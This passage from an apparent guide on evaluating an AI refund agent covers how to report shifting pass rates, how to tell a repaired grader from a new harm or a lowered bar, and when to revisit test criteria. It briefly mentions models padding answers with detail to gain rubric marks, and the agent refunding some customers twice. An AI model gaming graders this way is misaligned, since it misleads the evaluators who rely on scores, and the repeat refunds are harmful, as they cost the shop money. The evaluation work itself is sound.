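The pass rate moves by less than half a percentage point, but the verdict changes twice. The shop should report all three rows, because a reader who saw only the last and compared it with the first test might think the new prompt had made the agent worse, and a reader who saw only the second wouldn't learn that the agent pays some customers twice.

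The release decision should follow the last row. The agent didn't disobey, because nobody had told it to refuse a second refund, but it would still cost the shop money. The shop should add the rule to its policy, make the refund tool reject repeat payments, and test the changed agent on new requests. It should also apply the new rule to the saved runs from its first test. The first version made one wrong refund, so two repeat refunds would have put it over the limit as well.

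Repeat refunds occurred in about 0.4% of runs, and a pilot of 50 runs has an 82% chance of containing none. A larger pilot might have exposed the missing rule sooner, but some harms are rare enough that even a careful team will discover them only after it has frozen its criteria.

### Repair, new harm or lower bar?

A team can see any of the three kinds of change as an improvement, and whether the score rises or falls doesn't show which kind it has made. Hasanbeig and colleagues point out that a higher pass rate after a revision may mean only that the grading became easier. But the higher rate can also be right, as when Anthropic corrected a CORE-Bench grader that had rejected accurate answers. To tell the changes apart, the team needs evidence that doesn't depend on the score.

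| Change | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a grader | Reading split orders correctly | The old verdict contradicts the rule as written |
| Adding a harm | Forbidding repeat refunds | Someone is worse off, whichever agent or employee does it |
| Lowering the bar | Allowing six wrong refunds | Only the agent's result |

When the team repairs the grader, someone who doesn't know the agent's score should compare the disputed runs with the written rule. The repaired grader should still catch the 60 faults that the shop planted when it first checked the grader. The team also has to examine passes as carefully as failures. If staff had read only the four failed runs, they would have found the error that lowered the agent's score but not the missing rule that raised it.

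*APTER* (2026), a method for training models with expert rubrics, uses a similar division. When an expert and a model grader disagree, the expert decides whether the problem is the response, the grader's judgment, the rubric for that question, or the underlying criteria. Each problem is corrected differently, so a grader's mistake doesn't lead to a rule being rewritten.

Adding a new harm to the standard requires a reason that would apply to any agent. A rule against refunding the same toaster twice qualifies, because the shop would also object if an employee did it. *RubricArmor* (2026) tells its reviewing model to reject restrictions that the task doesn't support, and warns that a changed verdict alone doesn't prove that a repair works. Without such a check, a team that preferred a rival supplier could keep adding rules until the current agent failed.

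Lowering the bar can be harder to spot. The shop set its limit at two wrong refunds in 1,258 runs to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than the 0.5% it accepts. With six, the observed rate is 0.48%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.94%. Someone at the shop might argue for accepting the six because 0.48% is below 0.5%. That would mean giving up the confidence level, which nobody had a reason to do before seeing the result.

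A team can have a good reason to relax a limit. The shop's 1% limit on false statements, for example, depends on how many cases staff can correct. If the shop hired someone and doubled that number, the same reasoning would support a 2% limit. The timing would still look suspicious if the agent had just scored 1.7%. A hiring decision dated before the test would help allay that suspicion, as would a manager's signature accepting the extra cost. The team should also ask itself whether it would have changed the limit if the agent had passed.

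When the evidence is unclear, a cautious approach is to let a change to the criteria apply immediately if it makes the agent fail, because a mistake would usually only cause a delay. If the change makes the agent pass, it should wait for a fresh test under the new criteria.

### When should a team review its criteria?

The shop's record lists events that require a new test, such as a change of model. A retest shows whether the agent still meets the standard, but the same events can also make the standard outdated. AISI discovered this when it kept its old judgment about internet access as models became more capable.

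A more capable model may find routes that earlier ones couldn't, or fail in ways nobody has seen. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a system that adds criteria to its rubrics while a model is training. By the end, the rubrics had gained requirements for evidence and rules against padding an answer with detail, which a model might do to gain marks. Before the shop upgrades its model, it should run a new pilot and read the runs without assuming its existing list of failures is complete.

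New tools call for a review because they make new harms possible. If the agent could send emails, the shop would need rules about who may receive them. A new use can also change what an old criterion means. On the phone, for example, the agent can't rely on a customer having logged in, and a family member may be listening. Permissions need checking even when nothing obvious has changed. CAISI plans to keep monitoring how models try to use the internet to see whether its access rules still suit its tests.

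A test that every version passes also deserves a review, but not automatic deletion. Anthropic stops using such tests to measure what an agent can do and uses them to check that it can still do it. Hasanbeig and colleagues flag any criterion that gives every attempt the same verdict, but note that good agents may all satisfy a necessary safety rule.

If every version passes the shop's identity test, the agents may be reliable, the impostor requests may be too easy to catch, or the grader may have stopped working. The shop can check the grader on a run that contains a known breach, then write more convincing impostor requests. It can also decide in advance when to make the requests harder. Vaccaro's template allows rules such as switching to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%, as long as the team writes the rule down first. The shop should keep the old requests as well, because a later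 version may start to fail them.
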